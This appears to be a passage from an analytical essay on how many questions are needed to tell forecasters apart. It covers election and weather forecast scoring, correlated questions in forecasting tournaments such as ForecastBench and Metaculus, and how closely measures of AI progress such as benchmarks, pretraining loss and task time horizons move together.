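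But the gain depends on some elections being lopsided. If the predicted margins are typically only 2 points from a tie and the errors stay the same, the forecaster needs about 42 elections when scored on winners and still needs 27 when scored on margins. Gelman similarly concedes that most presidential elections since 2000 have been so close that a coin flip "wasn't so bad" as a forecast, and that if they all stay as close as 2016 and 2020, national forecasts won't be much better than coin flips.

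G. Elliott Morris, then at FiveThirtyEight, added in the same exchange that a coin-flipper doesn't know that Wyoming votes Republican and Connecticut votes Democratic. Getting such states wrong would hurt the score far more than hedging in the close ones could help it. Morris proposed using each state's previous result as a more sensible baseline. The economist Rajiv Sethi suggested having the coin-flipper trade against a prediction market, and expected the coin-flipper to lose very large sums.

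Grimmer, Knox and Westwood replied that old forecasts look reasonable in retrospect, but that someone who began in 1980 and called 85% of elections could not be distinguished from the coin-flipper until 2028. A pundit who recognised the obvious elections would be harder to beat than the coin-flipper. Their reply addresses the suggestion of a better baseline but not the point about margins, because they calculated the 48 years by counting winners. Gelman seems right that serious forecasts are easy to tell from coin flips if we include safe states and lopsided elections.

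The two sides agree that accuracy alone can't identify the best of several reasonable forecasts. Gelman writes that there are too few elections and the methods keep changing. Westwood points out that people trusted FiveThirtyEight in 2016 because of how it had done in 2008 and 2012. Data can still expose a very bad model, such as those that gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance of winning in 2016.

### A wave in 2026

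The midterm elections of November 2026 also led to a quick ranking of forecasters. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, reports that FiftyPlusOne, a new site that Morris helps run, had given the Democrats a 98% chance of winning the House of Representatives. Nate Silver's Silver Bulletin gave them 96%, the markets Polymarket and Kalshi about 94%, and Decision Desk HQ 84%. The Democrats won easily, with a projected 255 to 260 of the 435 seats.

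Control of the House is a single outcome. It favours the 98% forecast over the 84% forecast by a ratio of 0.98/0.84, or 1.17 to 1, far below the 20 to 1 that a sequential test requires. The ratio between the first- and second-place forecasts is 1.02 to 1.

The next day, *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (Morris, 2026) drew on thousands of forecasts for individual races. These carry more information than a single call, and they include vote shares. But one national wave moved many of the seats, so a forecaster who leaned slightly more Democratic than the others in every race would have gained on many of them at once. FiftyPlusOne may well have the best model, but a single midterm, in the site's first year, can't establish that.

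Comparing forecasters with a market removes part of a wave's effect on their scores. In *Midterm polls, prediction markets ride "blue wave" to death or glory* (Croucher, 2026), several political scientists said that the markets largely reflect the polls, so the two would be right or wrong together. What remains is the disagreement between forecaster and market, which is often small. *The New York Times* analysis quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) found that markets did no better than statistical forecasts for most of the race and did better only near Election Day, when the polls were out of date. That finding also rests on one election season.

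### Dependence between days

Weather forecasters get new outcomes every day, but they don't treat each day as an independent test, because a weather pattern can last a week and a model that handles it badly will score badly for most of that week. In 2010 the meteorologist Daniel Wilks calculated how this affects the Brier score of rain forecasts. *Quantifying the predictability of a predictand* (Jarman and Smith, 2018) summarises his result. Ordinary formulas make the score look more precise than it is, so forecasters too often mistake luck for skill, and Wilks supplied corrections to the sample size. The problem gets worse as forecasts improve, because accurate forecasts of persistent weather must themselves be persistent, and it is also worse for rarer events.

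A common correction needs only the correlation between one day's score difference and the next day's, *r*₁. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025), which compares AI weather models, uses

$$n_{\text{eff}}=n\,\frac{1-r_1}{1+r_1}.$$

With a correlation of 0.1 between consecutive days, a year of daily forecasts counts as about 299 independent days. With a correlation of 0.3 it counts as about 197, and with 0.5 as about 122. The effective sample size keeps growing as the record gets longer, because the correlation between two days fades as they get further apart. For questions that share one driver, it has a ceiling.

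The correction can be very large. *GraphCast* (2022) compares an AI model with a leading conventional forecast, using two forecasts a day throughout 2018. The nominal sample was 730 score differences. The researchers had to multiply the standard errors by between 1.21 and 6.75, depending on the variable, the altitude and how far ahead the forecast looked. The effective sample size was therefore between 501 and 16. (They scored errors in quantities such as temperature, not probabilities, but the reasoning is the same.)

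Resampling can account for dependence between days without a formula. *GenCast* (2023) compares Brier skill scores by drawing 10,000 artificial records from the real one, in runs of neighbouring days. Each run keeps a stretch of bad days together, so the spread of the 10,000 averages reflects the dependence. Drawing single days would break up these stretches and make the average look more certain than it is.

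Jarman and Smith show the effect in a simple simulated system. They divided 128 successive scores into eight groups of 16 and compared the group averages. The variance of these averages was about three times what it was after the scores were shuffled into random order, so the average of each group of 16 was about as precise as an average of five independent scores.

Their most useful result for other fields is that scores can be independent from day to day even when outcomes are not. They simulated a quantity that each day kept 90% of its previous value and added a random shock. A forecaster who used yesterday's value missed only the new shock, so the scores were independent from day to day. The scores of a forecaster who always gave the long-run distribution had a day-to-day correlation of about 0.81. By the formula above, 1,000 days count as 1,000 independent observations for the first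 forecaster but only about 105 for the second. Differences between the two forecasters' scores would also be correlated from day to day, because the second forecaster's scores are.

Economists have adopted similar corrections. In *Asymptotic variance of Brier (skill) score in the presence of serial correlation*, Lahiri and Yang (2016) applied such a correction to probabilities from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and found that conventional formulas understated how much the scores vary by chance.

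### What carries over to AI questions

The foundation can use the meteorologists' methods. It can score both advisers on the same questions, order the differences in their scores by date, and resample them in blocks. It can also ask the advisers to revise their probabilities as news arrives, since someone who holds the same view of AI progress for five years is like the forecaster who always gives the long-run distribution.

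The time scale of weather doesn't carry over to AI progress. A year of weather contains dozens of separate spells, so a meteorologist can measure how quickly the dependence fades. If a boom in AI investment lasts three years, a three-year record contains only one spell, and the foundation has no other spell to compare it with.

Elections are a closer parallel to AI questions than weather is, because many outcomes are decided at once and a common swing affects them all. If a year of AI questions gave the foundation as much information as one simulated election, it would take 14 to 22 years to distinguish a perfect adviser from a serious rival. The real figure could be lower, because revenues, release dates and benchmark scores are more varied than states voting on the same two candidates, and an adviser's forecasts can be above the market's on some questions and below them on others. It could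 also be higher, because the simulation held the world and the forecasts constant, while an AI adviser built on a language model may be replaced several times before the record is complete.

Gelman's point about margins applies especially to AI forecasting, because many AI questions are about whether a number will pass a threshold. If the threshold is 80%, benchmark scores of 79% and 40% both count as "no". When a quantity follows a bell curve of known width, 100 yes-or-no results with the threshold at the average estimate that average only as precisely as 64 exact values would. With the threshold two standard deviations from the average, they are only as precise as about 13 exact values. Scoring forecasts of the number itself would recover the lost information, but 40 exact results from the same year of fast progress would still all be affected by whatever made progress fast.

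## Skill differences found in tournaments and benchmarks

Questions about wars, elections, share prices and epidemics have many drivers instead of one, so a tournament that covers them all has questions closer to independent than a set of 40 questions about AI. Such tournaments have shown lasting differences in skill among people, and some clear gaps between people and language models. Gaps among the best forecasters are usually too small to detect with the number of questions available.

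### How well past accuracy predicts later accuracy

Much of the evidence about human forecasters comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won a geopolitical forecasting tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. Each season lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions. At the end of each season, the project ranked its forecasters and named the best of them superforecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein recommend the same approach to anyone with enough time and money. They suggest recruiting thousands of people, asking 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keeping the top 2% of forecasters.

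This rule of thumb is meant for screening thousands of volunteers. Many of them are careless or badly calibrated, and 100 questions are plenty to weed those out. A few lucky people will get into the top 2%, but they do little harm if the organiser averages the whole group's forecasts. The rule looks optimistic for the foundation, which wants to rely on one adviser and would therefore be harmed more by a lucky pick. An adviser who correctly departs from the market by 10 points has only about a 26% chance of showing an edge in 100 questions.

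Researchers measure persistence by correlating people's accuracy on one set of questions with their accuracy on another. Most of the figures below come from Atanasov and Himmelstein's review. The last comes from *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which mainly tests whether a language model can judge forecasters' written reasoning.

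| What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, random halves of each person's questions | 0.75 |
| Same project, leaderboard rank in successive seasons | 0.37 and 0.44 |
| Same project, rank by prediction-market earnings in successive seasons | 0.25 and 0.18 |
| IARPA's next tournament, 326 volunteers, two sets of 94 questions | 0.36 |
| Same tournament, 547 paid online workers | 0.54 |
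| Good Judgment Project, accuracy in successive seasons, adjusted for participation | 0.70 |

The 0.75 correlation is impressive because each half held only about 21 questions per person. However, random halves cover the same period. In a quiet year, someone who always bets on the status quo does well on both halves, which raises the correlation. Comparing ranks in successive seasons comes closer to what the foundation needs to know. Ranks persist less between seasons than scores do between halves, although the figures aren't strictly comparable because ranks and scores are different measures.

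The 0.70 correlation is also between successive seasons, but Karvetski and colleagues multiplied each person's average by the share of questions that person answered. This keeps someone with a few lucky answers from looking exceptional. It also means the correlation partly reflects how steadily people took part.

If scores follow a bell curve, people in the top 2% average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between seasons is 0.4, their expected score next season is about one standard deviation above the mean, near the 83rd percentile. If it is 0.7, their expected score is near the 95th percentile. They remain above average in both cases, but luck accounted for much of their original position at the very top.

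Past accuracy is a much weaker predictor of how well any single forecast will do. Karvetski and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.13 between a person's accuracy in the previous season and how far one of their forecasts beat the recent crowd median, so past accuracy explained less than 2% of the variation. In the volunteer season of IARPA's second tournament, the number of forecasts people made, a measure of effort, predicted their later accuracy better than their estimated ability did until about 40 questions had resolved.

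### ForecastBench's test

ForecastBench compares forecasters with a paired bootstrap. It draws questions at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original set, then averages the differences between two forecasters' scores on those questions. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the average difference depends on which questions were included.

In the first round, held in 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.096 (95% interval 0.076 to 0.116), and the best language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 (0.099 to 0.146). The intervals overlap, and for two unrelated samples the gap would be only about 1.7 standard errors. But both scored worse on the same questions, and Karger and colleagues' paired test gave a p-value below 0.001, which corresponds to at least 3.1 standard errors.

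They caution that this test treats questions as independent, so it may overstate their confidence if accuracy is correlated within topics or if most events are correlated with each other. They are "somewhat reassured" because the questions come from diverse fields and sources.

Using diverse questions reduces the correlation between them, but even a small correlation would weaken the result. If the p-value was exactly 0.001, an average correlation of 0.013 between the score differences on the 200 questions would raise it to 0.05. If nine sources supplied about 22 questions each, a correlation of 0.12 within each source and none between sources would have the same effect. A correlation that high seems possible among questions about whether different share prices will rise, which make up one of the sources. The benchmark also asks each question based on a dataset several times, with different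 resolution dates, so the 200 questions produced 498 scores. Scores on the same question are likely to be correlated. For example, a share price that is up after 90 days has a good chance of still being up after 180.

The correlation would matter less if the superforecasters were more bullish than the model on some shares and less bullish on others, because the effects of a general market rise would then largely cancel out. Karger and colleagues say they hope to study the problem in future work.

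### Metaculus's question weights

Metaculus decided in 2024 to correct for related questions in its tournament for forecasting bots. A question counts fully the first time, half when the organisers repeat it, a third the next time, and so on. In a group of *N* logically related questions, such as whether a number will exceed 0, 1 or 2, each gets a weight of

$$w=\frac{\log_2(N+1)}{N+1}.$$

The group's total weight, *Nw*, plays the role of an effective sample size. Setting it equal to *N*/[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*] gives the correlation that the formula implies:

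$$r=\frac{1/w-1}{N-1}.$$

| Questions in the group | Weight of each | Total weight | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 2.41 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.21 |
| 64 | 0.09 | 5.93 | 0.16 |

The formula implies that two questions in a large group are less alike than two in a small one, for no obvious reason. With a fixed correlation of 0.5, no group could count as more than two questions, but under this formula the total keeps growing as the group gets larger. Metaculus's example of a group of 64 is whether each team will win a basketball championship. Those outcomes have a slightly negative correlation because only one team can win, and they carry little information mainly because nearly all of them are close to certain. Metaculus considers the weights reasonable rather than exact, and much better than ignoring the problem,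 which seems right for groups of three to six.

For the significance test, Metaculus divides the weighted standard deviation of the score differences by the square root of the total weight to get the standard error of their weighted average. The *t*-test uses the total weight minus one as its degrees of freedom, which widens the interval a little more. The standard error is right if the implied correlations are right. For example, if three questions each have a weight of 0.5 and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their weighted sum is 0.25 × (3 + 6 × 0.5) = 1.5 times that of one question, which matches their total weight of 1.5.

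About 40% of the questions in the 2024 tournament had a weight of 1, and the rest had weights between 0.4 and 0.6. So 100 questions counted as roughly 70, and intervals became about 20% wider. Rankings changed much more. One of Metaculus's own bots rose from 13th to 6th because three of its worst results were on geomagnetic storms and together counted as one and a half questions. Another bot fell from 18th to 36th, although it had answered over 100 questions.

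None of the bots was significantly better than the professional forecasters at that stage, and eight were significantly worse. A weighted bootstrap gave similar results but usually narrower intervals. For the leading bot, the bootstrap interval ran from −8 to +21, compared with −14 to +28 for the *t*-test. For a bot with a total weight of only five, the bootstrap interval was −4 to +10 and the *t*-test interval was −115 to +130. The bootstrap only resamples the scores a bot already has, so if there are few and they happen to be similar, the average will look precise. Metaculus chose the *t*-test for this reason.

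Metaculus also left out questions that resolved early. Early resolutions can distort scores when questions ask whether something will happen by a deadline, as many AI questions do. Suppose a ten-year tournament has 100 such questions, each with a 20% chance of resolving "yes". After one year, about two of the events have happened, and no question can have resolved "no" yet. On those two, a forecaster who said 50% scores 0.25, while one who correctly said 20% scores 0.64 (lower is better). Until the deadline, the forecasters who score best are those who expect everything to happen.

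The weights apply only to questions that are visibly related, so they don't solve the foundation's main problem. Questions about a benchmark score, a company's revenue and a release date would probably each count in full, even if the pace of AI progress drove all three.

### Bots, professionals and superforecasters

In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus had ten professional forecasters answer 96 of the 348 questions in its bot tournament. *Q2 AI Benchmark Results* (Wilson and Bash, 2025) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by more than four standard errors (p = 0.00001). Luck can't plausibly explain a gap that large if the questions are independent.

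By spring 2026 the gap between professionals and bots had shrunk or disappeared. Metaculus's tournament that season had 173 bots and 297 questions, 99 of which were also answered by ten professionals. The bots' average head-to-head score was −1.25. If their scores varied as much as those of the leading bot in 2024, the 95% interval would be about ±14 points. With a third of that variation, which is more plausible for a team, it would be about ±5. So the professionals may still be slightly better than the bots, or slightly worse.

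AI appears to do less well in Metaculus's other ranking, a leaderboard that runs major models with one fixed prompt on most open questions (*FutureEval*). According to Metaculus's *AI forecasting in 2026*, AI came close to the Community Prediction there but stayed behind the professionals. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* interprets the results up to May 2026 the same way. The two rankings don't necessarily conflict, because tournament entrants build their own systems around a model and may average many of its forecasts.

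The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports one-sided p-values from tests of whether a system is as accurate as the superforecasters. They were 0.41 for a system from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These correspond to gaps of 0.2 to 1.1 standard errors, so the data are compatible with parity, but they are also compatible with a meaningful gap. Even if a system had answered the same 200 questions as the superforecasters and typically differed from them by 15 points, the chance of detecting a gap of 0.026 would have been only 80%, and the superforecasters' whole lead over the best model in 2024 was that size.

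The new systems answered different questions from the human forecasters, so the comparison depends on the benchmark's difficulty adjustment. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the human baseline comes from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is sound, and the institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also points out that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term or based on datasets.

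A reader of Bastani and colleagues raised another objection, this time in favour of the models, noting that the benchmark compares a single model with the median forecast of a crowd. Each question had an average of eight superforecasters in 2024, so a system that matched their median would probably be better than a typical superforecaster whom the foundation might hire.

Few human or AI forecasters have beaten the market. Dominus examined 527 ForecastBench entrants in August 2026. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the market price they were given, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The correction is harsh on the superforecasters because they were not picked from the 527 for their score. However, their record on market questions is short.

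### Larger question sets

Researchers can avoid small samples by taking questions from prediction markets. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, without news or prices. About half resolved after the cutoff date that the researchers used to rule out memorised answers. On these later questions, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while a constant forecast equal to the share of questions that resolved "yes" scored about 0.216. The models' lead of 0.024 to 0.033 is much larger than sampling error would explain, but the baseline is weak, and the study didn't compare the models with market prices.

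In the same data, pairing the models' scores by question makes differences easier to detect. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.183 and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.192, with intervals that overlap heavily. As separate samples, they would differ by about 1.2 standard errors. But the six models' squared errors had an average correlation of 0.62 across questions. When two forecasters' errors are equally variable, that correlation means a paired comparison needs only 38% as many questions as an unpaired one. Pairing brings the gap to about two standard errors, and Li and colleagues' paired interval just excludes zero. The newer model was therefore probably worse on these questions, although this was one of five comparisons. A larger Qwen model beat a smaller one by 0.024, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

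*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) presents a still larger set, Prophet Arena, with 1,367 events containing 72,136 yes-or-no markets, or about 53 per event. An event might be a basketball championship, with a market for each team, or which people the US president will meet this year. If the score differences within an event had a correlation of 0.1, 53 markets would count as about 8.5 independent questions. With a correlation of 0.5, they would count as about two. The number of events is therefore a safer guide to sample size than the number of markets, though even separate events may share causes.

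Every model in Prophet Arena gets the same news reports and current market prices. This separates reasoning from search skill, but it also lets a model keep its forecast close to the market price. Yang and colleagues found that many models were well calibrated and some had promising returns, but that the models incorporated information more slowly than the market as an event neared resolution.

### Machine-written questions and the effective count

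Bosse and colleagues had language models write the questions. They list independent outcomes among the qualities of a good question set, and criticise earlier automated sets for containing highly correlated questions about recurring data. To check for variety, they sorted their 1,499 questions into 12 topics and had a model rate random pairs within each topic. The model rated 70% of these pairs as completely different and none as duplicates.

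Questions can differ in wording and still resolve together. The set includes three questions about the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season: whether it will have at least 15 named storms, whether it will have at least four major hurricanes, and whether its total storm energy will pass a threshold. Another 121 questions concern diplomacy over the war in Gaza, and a ceasefire or its collapse could settle many of them. All 1,499 questions were due to resolve between mid-October and the end of December 2025.

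Questions on different topics can also share a cause, which sorting them by topic would miss. Bosse and colleagues noticed that plans announced by large institutions almost never happen within three months. Of all the questions, 29% resolved "yes", while the models gave average probabilities between 37% and 42%. If a model's average forecast is 40%, lowering every forecast by 11 points would improve its Brier score by about 0.012, which is most of the 0.015 by which Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5. Knowing that institutions are slow is a real skill, but a model that learns it once can gain on hundreds of questions.

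Gemini 3 Pro came first in all 10,000 bootstrap samples. The result therefore doesn't depend on a few odd questions, but it might not hold in another quarter, because all the samples came from the same eleven weeks. If score differences on different questions have an average correlation of 0.001, the 1,499 questions carry as much information as 600 independent ones, or as 94 if the correlation is 0.01.

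The next table applies this reasoning to several of the results above. The last column gives the average correlation between score differences that would reduce each lead to 1.645 standard errors, the threshold of a one-sided 5% test. Some standard errors are estimated from typical departures or from the published intervals.

| Lead | Questions | Standard errors if independent | Correlation that would erase it |
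|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals over bots, Metaculus 2025 | 96 | 4.3 | 0.06 |
| Superforecasters over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ForecastBench 2024 | 200 | at least 3.1 | 0.013 |
| Larger Qwen over smaller, Li and colleagues | 1,502 | 4.8 | 0.005 |
| Gemini 3 Pro over GPT-5, Bosse and colleagues | 1,499 | 3.9 | 0.003 |
| Opus 4.1 over Opus 4.6, Li and colleagues | 1,501 | 2.0 | 0.0003 |

Correlation between questions matters most for the largest question sets, because they can detect gaps so small that even a slight correlation makes them indistinguishable from chance. The average correlation depends on how the questions cluster. If 1,499 questions came from 100 unrelated topics with about 15 questions each, a correlation of 0.2 within topics would average about 0.002 across all pairs, and Gemini 3 Pro's lead would still be distinguishable from chance. With Bosse and colleagues' 12 broad topics,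 about 12% of all pairs share a topic, so a correlation of only 0.025 within topics would make the lead indistinguishable from chance.

Automated questions increase the effective sample size when they cover new topics or periods, but add little when they are additional questions about the same events. They cost little to produce, so it is practical to write a new set every quarter. This would help more than writing a larger set in any one quarter.

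### From mixed topics to AI

The foundation could hire whoever has the best record on mixed questions and hope that the skill carries over to AI. As some evidence for this, Atanasov and Himmelstein cite Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts, in which accuracy inside an expert's specialty correlated with accuracy outside it, at 0.39 for calibration and 0.31 for telling apart events that happened from those that didn't. The true correlations may be higher, since chance in both scores lowers the measured ones.

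With a correlation of 0.35, someone two standard deviations above average on general questions is expected to be 0.7 standard deviations above average on AI questions, and has about a 77% chance of being above average on them. A general record is therefore useful for drawing up a shortlist.

It is hard to say whether specialists would do better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on 38 tournament questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. If the two groups' forecasts typically differed by 15 percentage points, a test on 38 independent questions would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap in accuracy only if the gap was at least 0.06, which is far larger than most gaps between good forecasters.

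Mixed question sets also contain few questions about AI. Science and technology as a whole made up 4% of ForecastBench's question bank in 2024 and 6% of Li and colleagues' later questions. Suppose an adviser has answered 700 questions, 30 of them about AI. If they beat the baseline by 0.02 on the other 670 but do worse than it by 0.05 on the AI questions, their overall edge is still 0.017. If their forecasts differ from the baseline by 15 points, the standard error of that edge is about 0.006, so the drop of 0.003 would be too small to notice in the total.

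## How closely measures of AI progress move together

The foundation can avoid this dilution by scoring only AI questions, but then the correlation between those questions matters a great deal. The examples so far used made-up correlations, most often 0.1. A range of 0.05 to 0.3 is easier to defend than the figure of around 0.7 suggested by data on AI benchmarks, because those data mostly compare models with one another, while the foundation needs to know whether surprises occur together. The lower range still rests partly on guesswork.

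### One general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general ability to explain the pattern. Researchers now apply similar statistics to AI models.

Benchmark scores can be arranged in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. If the models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, a single number per model is enough to reconstruct most of the table. Principal component analysis calculates this number as a weighted sum of the model's scores, with the weights chosen to account for as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. Factor analysis is similar but focuses on the variation the benchmarks share.

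*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes a factor analysis of 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and a standard check did not support adding a second. Epoch AI found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs of different kinds.

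The two results fit together. If *n* measures all have correlation *r* with one another, the first component's share of the variation is

$$\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n},$$

which is the formula for effective sample size turned upside down. With 17 measures and a correlation of 0.73, the share is 75%, and 17 questions would count as 1.3 independent ones. Two hundred would count as 1.4.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used the data behind the organisation's Capabilities Index and found a smaller first component, which explained about half the variation. The second component was only borderline distinguishable from noise. It was high for models that are good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component, the "Claudiness" of the title, all came from Anthropic, and the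 five lowest all came from OpenAI.

The Capabilities Index itself puts 39 benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares the idea to chess, where puzzles can have ratings just as players do. Each model has a capability *C*, each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, and the expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}.$$

A model whose capability *C* equals a benchmark's difficulty *D* scores 50%. If *a*(*C* − *D*) rises from 0 to 2, the score increases to 88%, but going from 2 to 4 adds only 10 points. The same gain in general capability can therefore determine how a question about one benchmark resolves but barely change the score on a nearly saturated one.

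Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would explain why one factor accounts for so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, models have a single underlying ability that drives all their scores. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but surprises would affect them differently. In the deep world, a better training method would raise scores on every benchmark. In the contingent world, a breakthrough in mathematics would raise mathematics scores and little else, and the risk common to all benchmarks is that funding runs out. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not turn out exceptional at advanced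 mathematics.

### Surprises over time

Shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 4 to 12, because both grow with age. But anyone forecasting a child's vocabulary next year already knows the child will be a year older. A child whose feet grow faster than expected won't necessarily learn more words than expected.

Release dates cause the same problem for AI models. Suppose the scores on two benchmarks both rise by 20 points a year for five years, each with an independent error of about 5 points. Across models released evenly over the five years, the correlation between the two scores is 0.97, even though a surprise on one benchmark gives no information about the other. Among models released within a six-month period, the correlation is only 0.25. Epoch AI warns about this problem. Its time-horizon data run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models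 that far apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark.

A market price already includes the expected trend, so the effective sample size depends on the correlation between surprises, the gaps between outcomes and the baseline's forecasts. This correlation could be much lower than 0.73. It could conceivably be higher, because most forecasting questions are about the best score by any model, and one laboratory's weakness in mathematics doesn't matter if another's model is strong.

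None of these factor analyses measures the correlation of surprises. Measuring it would require forecasts of the same quantities, repeated over many years, and there are too few years here as well. With five annual lists of AI questions, an estimate of the year-to-year variance of the average surprise would have a typical error of about 70% of that variance.

One adjustment is possible without any new data. Questions with yes-or-no answers are less correlated than the quantities they ask about, because a threshold throws information away. If two quantities follow bell curves with correlation *ρ* and each has a 50% chance of passing its threshold, the correlation between the two answers is

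$$r=\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho.$$

A correlation of 0.5 between surprises becomes 0.33 between answers, and 0.2 becomes 0.13. The correlation between answers is even smaller for less likely events, falling to 0.25 when *ρ* = 0.5 and the chance of passing each threshold is 10%.

### Changes of pace

The best evidence that measures of AI progress share a common driver is that several of them sped up at about the same time in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of trend line on four measures, judging each by how well it predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These were the Capabilities Index, a mathematics index and the length of software tasks that models can complete. Reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as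 fast as other models.

The agreement is a little less impressive than it looks, because the Capabilities Index includes some of the benchmarks in the mathematics index. All three measures also concern programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and developers can train on them directly. The fourth measure, WeirdML, gives models five attempts at a machine-learning problem and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data and might have missed one.

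The change may not have happened across the whole industry. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's page of short posts begun in 2024, splits the index by laboratory. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024 and took over the frontier, so the frontier seemed to speed up. Anthropic's models didn't have a twofold speed-up until late 2025.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied that later acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's view that AI itself probably drove much of the gain, though without decisive evidence. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). nostalgebraist suspects instead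 that Anthropic was late in scaling up the training behind reasoning models. The two explanations have different consequences for a forecasting record. If AI is speeding up AI research, progress should soon accelerate at every laboratory, and nearly all AI questions depend on the same cause. But questions about OpenAI and Anthropic are partly separate tests if laboratories adopt the same method a year apart.

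#### Pretraining loss in 2026

The largest change of pace this year is in pretraining loss, which forecasters seldom ask about. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the log score of those predictions with the sign flipped, so lower is better. In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported this figure for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted a line with one bend to the losses of the 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

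Benchmark scores mostly didn't jump when progress in loss sped up, as they should have if loss drove everything else. The Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a METR note of 5 December, in which METR found no matching break in either the Capabilities Index or its own index. METR also now puts the acceleration in loss anywhere from four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. There is some sign of faster progress on benchmarks, but one high score is far from a sevenfold change. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Capabilities Index, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe as above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

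Earlier, the reverse happened. Loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a far more capable model released almost three years later (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Most of the gain in capability came from later stages of training, above all reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all.

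So AI capability has at least two drivers, and progress at OpenAI has alternated between them. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to separate the two in models that anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same loss, the Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (95% interval 35% to 75%), so about half of the progress came from something other than better text prediction. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models.

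The bend in OpenAI's loss could also be specific to OpenAI. A commenter, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, according to the METR analysis that Techkoll summarises. If gw is right, an adviser who predicted the drop knew something useful about one company's engineering but was not forecasting the pace of AI.

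#### Task time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calculates it from over a hundred tasks, mostly in software. Forecasting questions often use time horizons because they have grown steadily for years, roughly exponentially.

In January 2026, when the best model's horizon was about five hours, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged the forecast much too conservative. The twelve-hour estimate had a wide 95% interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's suite contained few tasks that long.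 By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

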